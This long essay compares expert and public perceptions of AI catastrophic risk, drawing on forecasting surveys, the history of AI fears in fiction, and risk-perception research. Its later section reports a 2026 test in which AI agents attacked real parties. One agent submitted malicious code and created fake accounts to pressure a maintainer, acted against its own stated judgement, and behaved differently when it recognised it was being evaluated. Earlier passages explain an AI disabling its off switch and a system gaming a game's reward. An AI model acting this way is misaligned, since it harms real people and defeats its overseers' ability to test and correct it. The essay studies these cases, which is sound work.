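Most of the experts who expected AI to cause a deadly accident did not expect it to kill a tenth of humanity, but they took the possibility seriously. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of these forecasts gives no median for the public, so it does not show whether experts or the public think an AI catastrophe is more likely.

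### Why the form of the question matters

A public median for catastrophe would need careful handling, because the format in which people answer can change their estimates enormously. For example, the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts taking part, according to Hadshar and the institute. The institute also surveyed the public about the risk of human extinction. The median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

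The first answer, 5%, is 750,000 times as large as the second, 1 in 15 million. That gap is far bigger than the factor of about sixty in the influenza experiment that Slovic and colleagues cited. Asking for a percentage makes whole numbers between 1 and 99 seem natural, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because both look small, without meaning odds of 1 in 100 or 1 in 20. The "1 in X" form makes it easy to write a large number, and people who want to say "almost impossible" may add zeros without considering that each one makes the stated risk ten times smaller. Neither answer is clearly what the public believes, and many people may have had no number in mind before they were asked.

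The form of the question can therefore change which group appears more worried. Suppose that specialists put the chance of extinction at 1%. That is a fifth of the public's first answer but 150,000 times its second. The format probably affects specialists less, since many had settled on a number before anyone surveyed them.

This problem is much less serious for the question about 50 deaths or $100 billion, because an answer of 35% is easy to express in either form. The reversed gap on that question is therefore stronger evidence than a gap between tiny probabilities would be.

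### How much do AI specialists disagree with one another?

The highest recent estimates come from people who work on preventing catastrophe. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability that humans would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median was 25%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

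These figures are not directly comparable with the estimates for an AI catastrophe. Permanent disempowerment could leave most people alive, and one respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10%. The question also did not limit the cause to AI. But 25% is five times the higher of the public's two median estimates of extinction, so AI safety leaders are very probably more alarmed than the public.

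Their alarm is not independent evidence that the danger is large. This conference invited people who already took such dangers seriously, and self-selection may explain part of their alarm, just as it may explain part of the Swedish nuclear waste experts' calm.

The 2022 tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, in which many people regard AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of the century at 12%, while the superforecasters put it at 2.1%. The median estimates for human extinction caused by AI were 3% and 0.38%, respectively.

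Later, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to work through their disagreement about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both groups were well informed, yet their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160, a much larger gap than the one between experts and the public over smaller disasters.

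Surveys of AI researchers in general seem to contradict each other too. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. Roughly 40% of them saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). But when O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what single thing about AI worried them most, only about 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

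Both results can be true, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in the distant future and still worry more about fake videos at the next election. The 3% figure also depends on how O'Donovan's team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk (3.4%), these come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two categories. That is a small minority, but about the same size as the largest single category. No one asked the public this question, so the answers do not measure a gap between researchers and the public.

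O'Donovan's team criticised the 2023 survey for treating AI researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and noted that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. The first criticism is fair, and the researchers who ran the survey agreed that AI experts may lack forecasting skill. That is a reason to distrust the probabilities as predictions, but they are still a useful record of how alarmed researchers are.

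Field surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate experience in machine learning, most of them academics, to find out why specialists disagree. Respondents rated their agreement with various statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academic researchers | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
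| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

On the first two statements, the safety researchers' answers differed greatly from everyone else's, while academics and industry staff gave similar answers. But even the academics and industry staff mostly agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At most about ten participants were safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship programme, so their averages are very rough.

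Field also found that many AI experts did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well.

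Field suggested that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research, but his evidence for that is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried choose to read about AI safety. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. Reading one short text is a poor substitute for knowing a field, but if ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, we might expect a larger effect.

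A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), included a wider range of specialists. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions more than once and see how others answered between rounds. The 272 participants assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current trends continue. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information.

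"Catastrophic" had a much broader meaning in this study, where it could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The forecasting panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion is therefore a better comparison than its question about an AI catastrophe. The panel's experts gave that smaller event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 15% chance by 2031.

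The Delphi estimates imply a much higher figure unless the risks overlap heavily. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks are surely not independent, since a single cyberattack could involve dangerous capabilities, weapons and careless competition. People who judge many possibilities one by one also tend to give them probabilities that add up to too much. The MIT figures are therefore poor evidence of how likely a disaster is, though they are good evidence that these experts worry about many different risks.

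Most comparisons with the public combine several of these specialist groups. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared academic economists, AI company employees and policy researchers separately with accurate forecasters and the public, but their questions were about the economy. A survey about catastrophe that also separated these groups, and used both answer formats, would resolve much of the remaining uncertainty.

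### Which way does the gap run?

| Measure and item | Specialists | Direction of the gap | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated concern about AI in daily life | AI experts in the US | Ordinary, and large | Pew Research Center |
| Belief that AI's risks outweigh its benefits | AI researchers at large | Ordinary | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Stated concern about job losses and human connection | AI experts in the US | Ordinary | Pew Research Center |
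| Stated concern about bias and inaccurate information | AI experts in the US | Little or no gap | Pew Research Center |
| Expectation that AI will destroy humanity or escape control within ten years | Academic AI researchers, mainly in Germany | Ordinary, on a coarse scale | Brauner and colleagues |
| Probability of an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 | AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers and economists | Reversed | Forecasting Research Institute |
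| Probability of an AI catastrophe | The same mixed group | Unknown | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment | AI safety leaders | Very probably reversed, from unmatched questions | Survey of 59 summit participants, February 2026 |

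## Did alarm about AI begin with specialists or with fiction?

In the play *R.U.R.* (1920), by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, artificial workers called robots rebel and kill every human but one. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing warned that machines might take control. Fiction came first, so AI seems to lack the profile's first feature, that concern starts with specialists. But most of the argument that worries AI safety researchers today came from mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers, and it differs from the plot of *R.U.R.*

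### The stories and the warnings

| Period | Well-known stories | Specialist warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1950 | *Frankenstein* (1818), *Erewhon* (1872), *R.U.R.* (1920) | No prominent ones |
| 1950s and 1960s | *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Alan Turing (1951), Norbert Wiener (1960), I. J. Good (1965) |
| 1970s to 1990s | *The Terminator* (1984), *The Matrix* (1999) | Few. Vernor Vinge (1993) is the best known |
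| 2000s | *I, Robot* (2004) | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro (both 2008) |
| 2010s | *Ex Machina* (2014), *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | Nick Bostrom (2014), Stuart Russell (2019) |

The stories go back much further than the table does. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) traces them to Greek legends such as that of Talos, a bronze giant that threw stones at ships approaching Crete. Medieval Europeans told stories of scholars who built a bronze head that could answer any question, and these usually ended badly.

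In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that thinking machines would soon surpass human intelligence and that people should then expect them to take control. In a radio talk the same year, he mentioned keeping machines subservient by turning off the power. Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine might pursue the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop it. He imagined a machine that had learned to win war games on points and therefore recommended a policy that would destroy its own country.

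The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. He called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

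The specialists' alarm was never fully independent of fiction. Turing told his audience to expect machines to take control as they do in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's novel about a country that destroyed its machines for fear of being ruled by them. Wiener liked to cite *The Monkey's Paw*, a 1902 horror story in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and Vinge, a computer scientist, also wrote science fiction novels.

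Other specialists were unconvinced from the start. Arthur Samuel, who had programmed a computer to play draughts, replied to Wiener in *Science* that a machine has no will of its own. For decades afterwards, few AI researchers paid the subject much attention.

### What did the specialists add?

Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out the idea now called instrumental convergence in 2008, arguing that AI systems with almost any goal would have reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time when left on, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first, its overall chance of success is 72% (0.8 × 0.9). Disabling its off switch would raise that to 90%. The calculation is the same if the task is to cure a disease, and it does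 not require the robot to hate or fear anyone.

The calculation assumes that the robot's only goal is to fetch the coffee. A robot that also gave serious weight to obedience would leave the switch alone, and critics can reasonably doubt that future AI will pursue any goal so single-mindedly. Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people want, so that they treat an attempt to switch them off as evidence that they are doing something wrong.

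Wiener's point about giving machines the wrong purpose has become the problem of specifying objectives. In 2016 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, described an AI system it had trained to play a boat-racing video game. The system earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same few targets over and over while its boat caught fire, and it scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

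| Idea | In well-known films | In the specialists' argument |
|---|---|---|
| The machine resists being switched off | Yes, in *2001*, and the *Terminator* series | Follows from almost any goal |
| People give it a badly specified goal | Rarely | Central since Wiener |
| It designs better versions of itself | Sometimes, with little explanation | Central since Good |
| It hates people or wants freedom | Often | Unnecessary |
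| It has a human body | Usually | Unnecessary |

The films therefore contained part of the argument. HAL, the spaceship's computer in *2001*, starts killing astronauts after learning that they plan to disconnect it. Skynet, the military computer network in the *Terminator* films, attacks when its operators try to shut it down. But HAL appears to be malfunctioning, and Skynet decides that all humans are its enemies. Neither story suggests that a properly working AI with an ordinary task might have the same reason to resist.

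Written fiction came closer to describing the problem of badly specified goals. In Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942), a robot runs in circles around a pool of selenium because two of its built-in rules balance each other. The specialists' main contribution was to explain why such failures might be general and might get worse as machines become more capable.

Even people who work on AI are often more familiar with the conclusion than with the argument for it. In Field's survey, 51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. Since 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, at least 14% must have accepted the conclusion without knowing the term (51 + 63 − 100). Some may know the idea under another name, but a drive that emerges spontaneously is also closer to Skynet than to the coffee robot. AI safety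 researchers agreed with the statement only slightly more than academics did (3.71 and 3.35 on a five-point scale), although the two groups disagreed much more about whether people could simply turn AI off.

### Does science fiction make people afraid of AI?

Many Americans were worried about AI before its best-known researchers and company leaders issued public warnings in 2023. In March 2020, more than half said they worried that AI might eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to the University of Delaware's *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*. Few of them had read Bostrom or Russell, so their worry may well have come from films.

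The same survey gives some reason to doubt that explanation. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) analysed what the survey's 1,936 respondents said when asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Only 11% mentioned science fiction. The *Terminator* films or Skynet came up 35 times and HAL 10 times, while 554 people mentioned robots, which may or may not have come from a film. The end of the world or an AI takeover was mentioned by 56 people, or 3%. Those who watched a lot of science fiction were no more likely than others to describe AI as dangerous.

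The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. Those who followed technology news had become more favourable to AI, perhaps because the news at the time presented AI as progress (55% of stories) more often than as a threat (33%). Watching science fiction did not by itself predict any change.

Science fiction viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who talked about technology nearly every day but hardly followed news about it, each step up on a four-step scale of science fiction viewing went with a fall of about a quarter of a point in support for AI, on a five-point scale (0.02 − 3 × 0.09). Among people who followed the news nearly every day but seldom talked about technology, each step went with a rise of about a fifth of a point (0.02 + 3 × 0.06). Whether a film alarms or excites people may depend on the setting. But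 these combinations together explained less than 1% of the variation in people's later attitudes.

An experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil (2021) gave Americans a text that presented AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box. Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The text affected their support for AI, but the pictures had no overall effect. Brewer and colleagues add that support was lowest when the menacing pictures accompanied the Pandora's box text. Frightening images may therefore strengthen a written warning but have little effect alone.

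Fiction has had similarly limited effects on opinion about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Paul Scharre, an American expert on these weapons, has wondered whether people would fear them if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films, according to ICDS (2018), an Estonian research centre. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this idea on 1,000 Americans and described the results on the website Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them. Neither did first asking people which science fiction films they had seen, which should have reminded them of the films.

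People who had seen many such films were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, especially if they had just answered the questions about films. But this was true only of the most devoted fans. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and many gave moral or tactical reasons. In an earlier article, Carpenter concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, whatever anyone calls them. But people do not always know where their fears come from, so their explanations are weaker evidence than the experiment.

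More recent surveys suggest that science fiction fans tend to like new technology. Bingaman and Tellesen's *The Future of Farming* (2025) found that Californians who watched a lot of science fiction were more favourable to AI in agriculture. Brewer and Cuddy's *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, which surveyed 1,015 Americans in February 2024, found that science fiction viewers were more likely to support research on copying human minds into computers, even though television dramas have shown people suffering after such a procedure. These findings make it harder to argue that fiction is the main source of fear, but they don't prove that fiction reassures anyone, because fans may have liked technology before they liked science fiction.

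All these studies compare people who watch more science fiction with people who watch less, or people who have just seen a frightening picture with people who have not. But nearly every adult in the United States already knows about murderous robots. If films have made everyone somewhat more afraid, these comparisons will miss it.

A comparison between countries might detect such a shared effect. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) notes that Japanese fiction presents intelligent machines as friends or tools, such as the robot cat Doraemon, more often than Western fiction does. If the Japanese public were also calmer about AI, that would fit the theory that films cause fear, but Japan differs from Western countries in many other ways that could also explain the calm.

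For *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked the British public about eight common hopes and fears from stories about AI. Respondents expressed more excitement than concern about only two of them, including the hope that AI will make life easier. The survey shows that the stories match what worries people, but not whether the stories caused the worry or writers chose plots that would frighten their audience.

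### What a disaster film did for climate change

The film *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, is about global warming, a hazard that alarmed scientists more than the public. In the film, warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz measured the film's effect with national surveys before and after its release, which he describes in an article of the same name. Afterwards, 83% of Americans who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. People who already cared about the climate may have been more likely to see it, but Leiserowitz reports that viewers were still more worried after he controlled for demographic and political differences.

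About 10% of Americans saw the film. If it caused the whole 11-point difference, it raised national concern by about one point. A separate poll (WorldPublicOpinion, 2004) found no significant effect of watching the film, but it may have included too few viewers to detect one, whereas Leiserowitz deliberately surveyed extra viewers.

In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) surveyed 301 filmgoers in Norwich, England, before and after they saw the film. Only 5% had come because they were interested in climate or the environment.

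| Measure | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about climate change (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Likelihood of experiencing climate change in their lifetime (1 to 8) | 5.55 | 5.32 |

After seeing the film, people were on average slightly more concerned about climate change. Concern rose for 26% of them, fell for 12% and stayed the same for the rest. They were also slightly less convinced that they would live to see climate change. Their concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species rose too, though the film was about neither, so some of the effect may have been general unease about the environment.

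Eleven of the filmgoers discussed the film a month later. One said it had made climate change more real than a page of statistics would. But he could not tell which parts were true and which Hollywood had invented, and thought the film would probably have had a stronger impact if he had known. Another found it so much like a fairy tale that the science was lost.

A talk about AI seems to have had a larger effect than any of these films. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if developers faced no restraints, rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates rose most among people who knew least about the subject. An audience that starts at 50% is unusual, and nobody knows how long the change lasted. But most people there had presumably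 heard of Skynet before the talk, and a serious argument still raised their median estimate.

### Does fiction make the danger vivid or ridiculous?

People had few images of climate change or drug-resistant bacteria, but there were famous films about AI before there was a public debate about it. Leiserowitz thinks images were the main strength of *The Day After Tomorrow*, because people who had only heard about rising seas could watch a wave sweep through Manhattan. If films make the dangers of AI as easy to picture, they should make the public more alarmed than specialists, as images of mushroom clouds probably did for nuclear power.

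But a vivid image can also make a danger easy to dismiss. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists warned in the British newspaper *The Independent* that people were not taking advanced AI seriously enough. The headline began with the title of *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas, and the article opened by asking readers not to dismiss the subject as science fiction. The Royal Society found that British news stories about AI safety usually carried a picture of the Terminator, partly because journalists in a hurry use familiar images. Journalists have no equivalent film image for antibiotic resistance.

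Specialists use the same images. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what worried them most, one cited people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not a rogue superintelligence like HAL or Skynet. Another complained that the public sees AI as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". The team printed these answers as examples from a total of 3,718, so they don't show how common the attitude is. But they show that a researcher may reject the film version of the danger without discussing Wiener's or Omohundro's version.

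The Norwich results suggest that a film can make people both more concerned about a hazard and less convinced that it will happen. This would fit the American surveys in which the public was more concerned than AI experts about AI in general but thought a deadly AI event less likely. It does not fit the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, in which the public thought AI much more likely than experts did to destroy humanity. The deadly event in the American survey was also more likely to be a cyberattack than a robot uprising, so films may have had little effect on the answers. On balance, fiction seems to have determined what people picture when they think of dangerous AI, but to have had only a small effect on how afraid they are.

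### How far does concern about AI start with specialists?

The general fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers came from fiction and legend, but the argument that a machine could be dangerous without malice, because of how it pursues an ordinary goal, came mainly from specialists. Karanam, who worked on O'Donovan's survey and thinks the media exaggerate the risk of extinction, nevertheless writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that computer scientists were among the first to raise the alarm about AI. Brauner and colleagues cite an argument by Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman that awareness of existential risk may come more from what experts say than from actual incidents.

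AI meets the criterion less well than ozone depletion or climate change. Chemists based their warning about ozone on laboratory work and calculations about real gases. Turing, Wiener and Good were reasoning about machines that did not exist, and experiments such as the boat race came half a century later. Some of the most influential people who developed the argument were also outsiders to AI research, including Bostrom, a philosopher, and Yudkowsky, who is self-taught. Most AI researchers did not share their alarm, whereas climate scientists came to agree broadly about warming.

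The argument that AI is dangerous therefore began with specialists, but the alarm began only partly with them. An American who said in the 2020 survey that AI might threaten the human race could have been thinking of Skynet or of a machine with a badly chosen goal, and the question did not distinguish between the two.

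## Is the danger from advanced AI invisible, diffuse and delayed?

A hazard counts as invisible if an exposed person cannot detect it unaided. More than a billion people use AI, but they cannot see in a chat window that a system has abilities that could do great damage, or that it may pursue a goal in ways its makers never intended. The danger from AI therefore seems to fit the definition at least as clearly as climate change, whose heatwaves people can feel.

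Developers also hide some dangerous abilities on purpose. They usually release their most advanced models with filters that block dangerous behaviour, such as help with cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, can have these filters switched off (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Specialists therefore see more dangerous versions of the models than the public does.

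Using AI may also make people feel safe. Earlier research reviewed in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* found that people tend to judge useful technologies as safer. Someone who has had thousands of harmless conversations with an AI is much like Weber's doctor, who remembers thousands of uneventful injections. But AI researchers use AI too, and they expect more benefit from it than the public does, so this effect probably reassures them at least as much.

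### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven AI models. The models worked as agents, carrying out many steps without supervision, and had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the filters off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

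In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reported in October that the attack had caused no real-world harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult task, which is close to what Wiener and Omohundro had warned about. In some runs, a faulty prompt contributed by making the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

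The model had described its targets as part of the exercise, so it might have been mistaken. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), working for AISI, tested that explanation by replaying the moment before the attack in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person. Yet it attacked in every replay they observed, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

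An ordinary user has almost no way to test a model except to ask it, and in this experiment the models' answers did not predict what they would do. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, by their own answers, an attack would do harm, although for three of the six this mismatch depended on how the researchers worded the question.

### Why AI is harder to measure than a virus or a gas

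Specialists can detect a virus with a laboratory test and carbon dioxide with a sensor. Neither changes because someone is measuring it, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 behaved better than the company's earlier models, but the researchers suspected this was partly because it was more aware that it might be under evaluation.

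Even without that problem, dangerous behaviour can be hard to find. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while preparing transcripts for an outside review.

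Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Anthropic reviewed using its own AI, Claude. The review found no further cases of similar severity. That is reassuring, but the check was less independent than a radon detector's reading, because Claude belongs to the same family of models it was checking.

The danger is therefore invisible to the public and only partly visible to specialists. Invisibility can explain why specialists are more alarmed than the public only if they can see something the public cannot, so it is a weaker explanation here. Climate scientists came to agree broadly because many independent instruments showed the same warming. AI specialists can reasonably interpret their test results in different ways, which may be one reason they disagree so much about catastrophe.

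### Do publicised incidents make the danger visible?

The July incident became public within about a week. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, described the malicious code and the fake identities in a British civil service magazine. The article's subheading used the words "went rogue" to describe the models. Anyone who reads such a report can learn that AI systems sometimes attack people without being told to.

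Some people exposed to the attack also noticed something wrong themselves. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment designed for such files. Both needed some knowledge of software, but not access to the model. AISI discovered the incident because its general security monitoring flagged unusual internet traffic, much as the alarms at a nuclear plant revealed the radon in Stanley Watras's house.

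But people who can see an attack still can't tell whether the AI they use would carry one out. A news report describes what one model did under particular conditions. AISI could not tell how likely such behaviour was in other settings, and saw no clear sign of it outside tests. Someone who reads about a house contaminated with radon can buy a kit and test their own, but AI users have no equivalent test.

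It is uncertain how much alarm the incident caused. Kasperson and colleagues argue that a harmless accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause great concern if people take it as a sign of worse to come, and this accident fits that description. However, it caused no casualties and produced no image comparable to the satellite pictures of the ozone hole. Measuring its effect would require surveys before and after the news, like those Leiserowitz conducted for *The Day After Tomorrow*.

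Visible incidents could also reduce the danger, because a hazard with several survivable warnings is much easier to manage than one whose first unmistakable sign is the catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, though others were less confident.

### Who would the victims be?

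When a company decides to train or release an AI model, nobody can name the people who would die in a resulting catastrophe. In this respect, the danger from AI is as diffuse as the danger from climate change.

Deaths from an AI catastrophe would be less diffuse than deaths from drug-resistant infections, though. Drug-resistant infections killed about 1.14 million people in 2021, or roughly one person in 7,000. If those deaths had been spread evenly around the world, someone who knew 150 people would have had about a 2% chance of losing one of them that year (150/7,000). An AI catastrophe would kill at least one person in ten within five years. If those deaths were also spread evenly, the same person would expect to lose 15 acquaintances, and the chance of losing none would be about one in seven million (0.9¹⁵⁰). The deaths would actually be spread unevenly, but almost everyone would know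 some of the dead.

The deaths could also come suddenly, although the definition allows five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, forecasters expected even the smaller event, which kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, to come mainly from cyberattacks, infrastructure errors or military AI. Such events happen at a specific time and place, and newspapers could name the victims within days, as they do after an air crash.

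Before a disaster happens, a risk has no identifiable victims, which may make it less moving. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. But the messages about jobs and children did not name individual victims either. They may have worked better because people found those harms more believable or expected them sooner. The identifiable-victim effect looks small in recent research, so either explanation seems more likely than the lack of named victims.

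### How long is the delay?

Experts generally expect a first major harm long before the most capable AI arrives. Forecasts by experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply a roughly 15% chance of the smaller event by 2031. They gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and thought that if it did, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. Together, these estimates imply about a 31% chance by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5).

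In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

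Specialists have tended to predict earlier dates for advanced AI over time. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022, their median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2060. A year later it was 2047. The wording of the question affected the answers more than the year of the survey did. Asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 2023 respondents gave a median of 2116.

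In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8.

| Group | Average forecast, summer 2025 | Average forecast, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The specialists and superforecasters raised their expectations, while the public's barely changed. If laypeople still think powerful AI is remote, delay will calm them more than it calms specialists, as the profile requires. There is no comparable series for the date of the first major harm. The forecasters gave their 2031 and 2035 figures before the July incident, so they may now expect it sooner.

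A shorter wait does not immediately make a danger feel close. Under the hyperbolic rule 1/(1 + D), where D is the delay in years, a disaster 24 years away feels 4% as bad as one today, one nine years away feels 10% as bad, and one a year away feels half as bad. The rule is only an illustration, but it suggests that people could accept an estimate of 2035 and still feel little urgency.

The delay in AI risk also differs from the delay in climate change. Carbon dioxide released today will warm the planet for centuries, so much of the harm comes long after the emissions. With AI, most of the delay comes before anyone has built a sufficiently dangerous system. Once such a system acted, people might die within days. Similarly, a nuclear plant can run safely for decades and then have an accident that unfolds within hours.

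### AI on the dread and unknown factors

Psychometric research on risk perception places invisibility and delay under an "unknown" factor and sudden mass death under a "dread" factor. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report by the European Food Safety Authority, adds that people dread hazards that are hard to reduce and dangerous to future generations. It also describes a third factor, the number of people exposed. An AI catastrophe would score as high as possible on that factor.

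*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) contains the largest set of ratings that includes AI. The set covers 1,004 hazards, including AI and nuclear energy, and nine qualities, such as how new a hazard is and whether it kills immediately or later. Together, these qualities explained about 82% of the variation in how risky people considered the hazards on average.

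The analysis of all 1,004 hazards together did not fully reproduce Slovic's two factors. The first factor, which was mainly dread, was much stronger than the second, which did not match Slovic's "unknown" factor. Some qualities expected to belong to the second factor, including how new a hazard was, were related at least as strongly to the first. The novelty of AI and the dread it arouses may therefore not be separate influences on public opinion.

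Hussain and colleagues could predict about 75% of the variation in hazards' perceived risk from the words people associate with them. Brewer and colleagues found that many Americans first associate AI with robots, so their rating of "AI" may be a poor guide to how they would rate a system with hidden aims.

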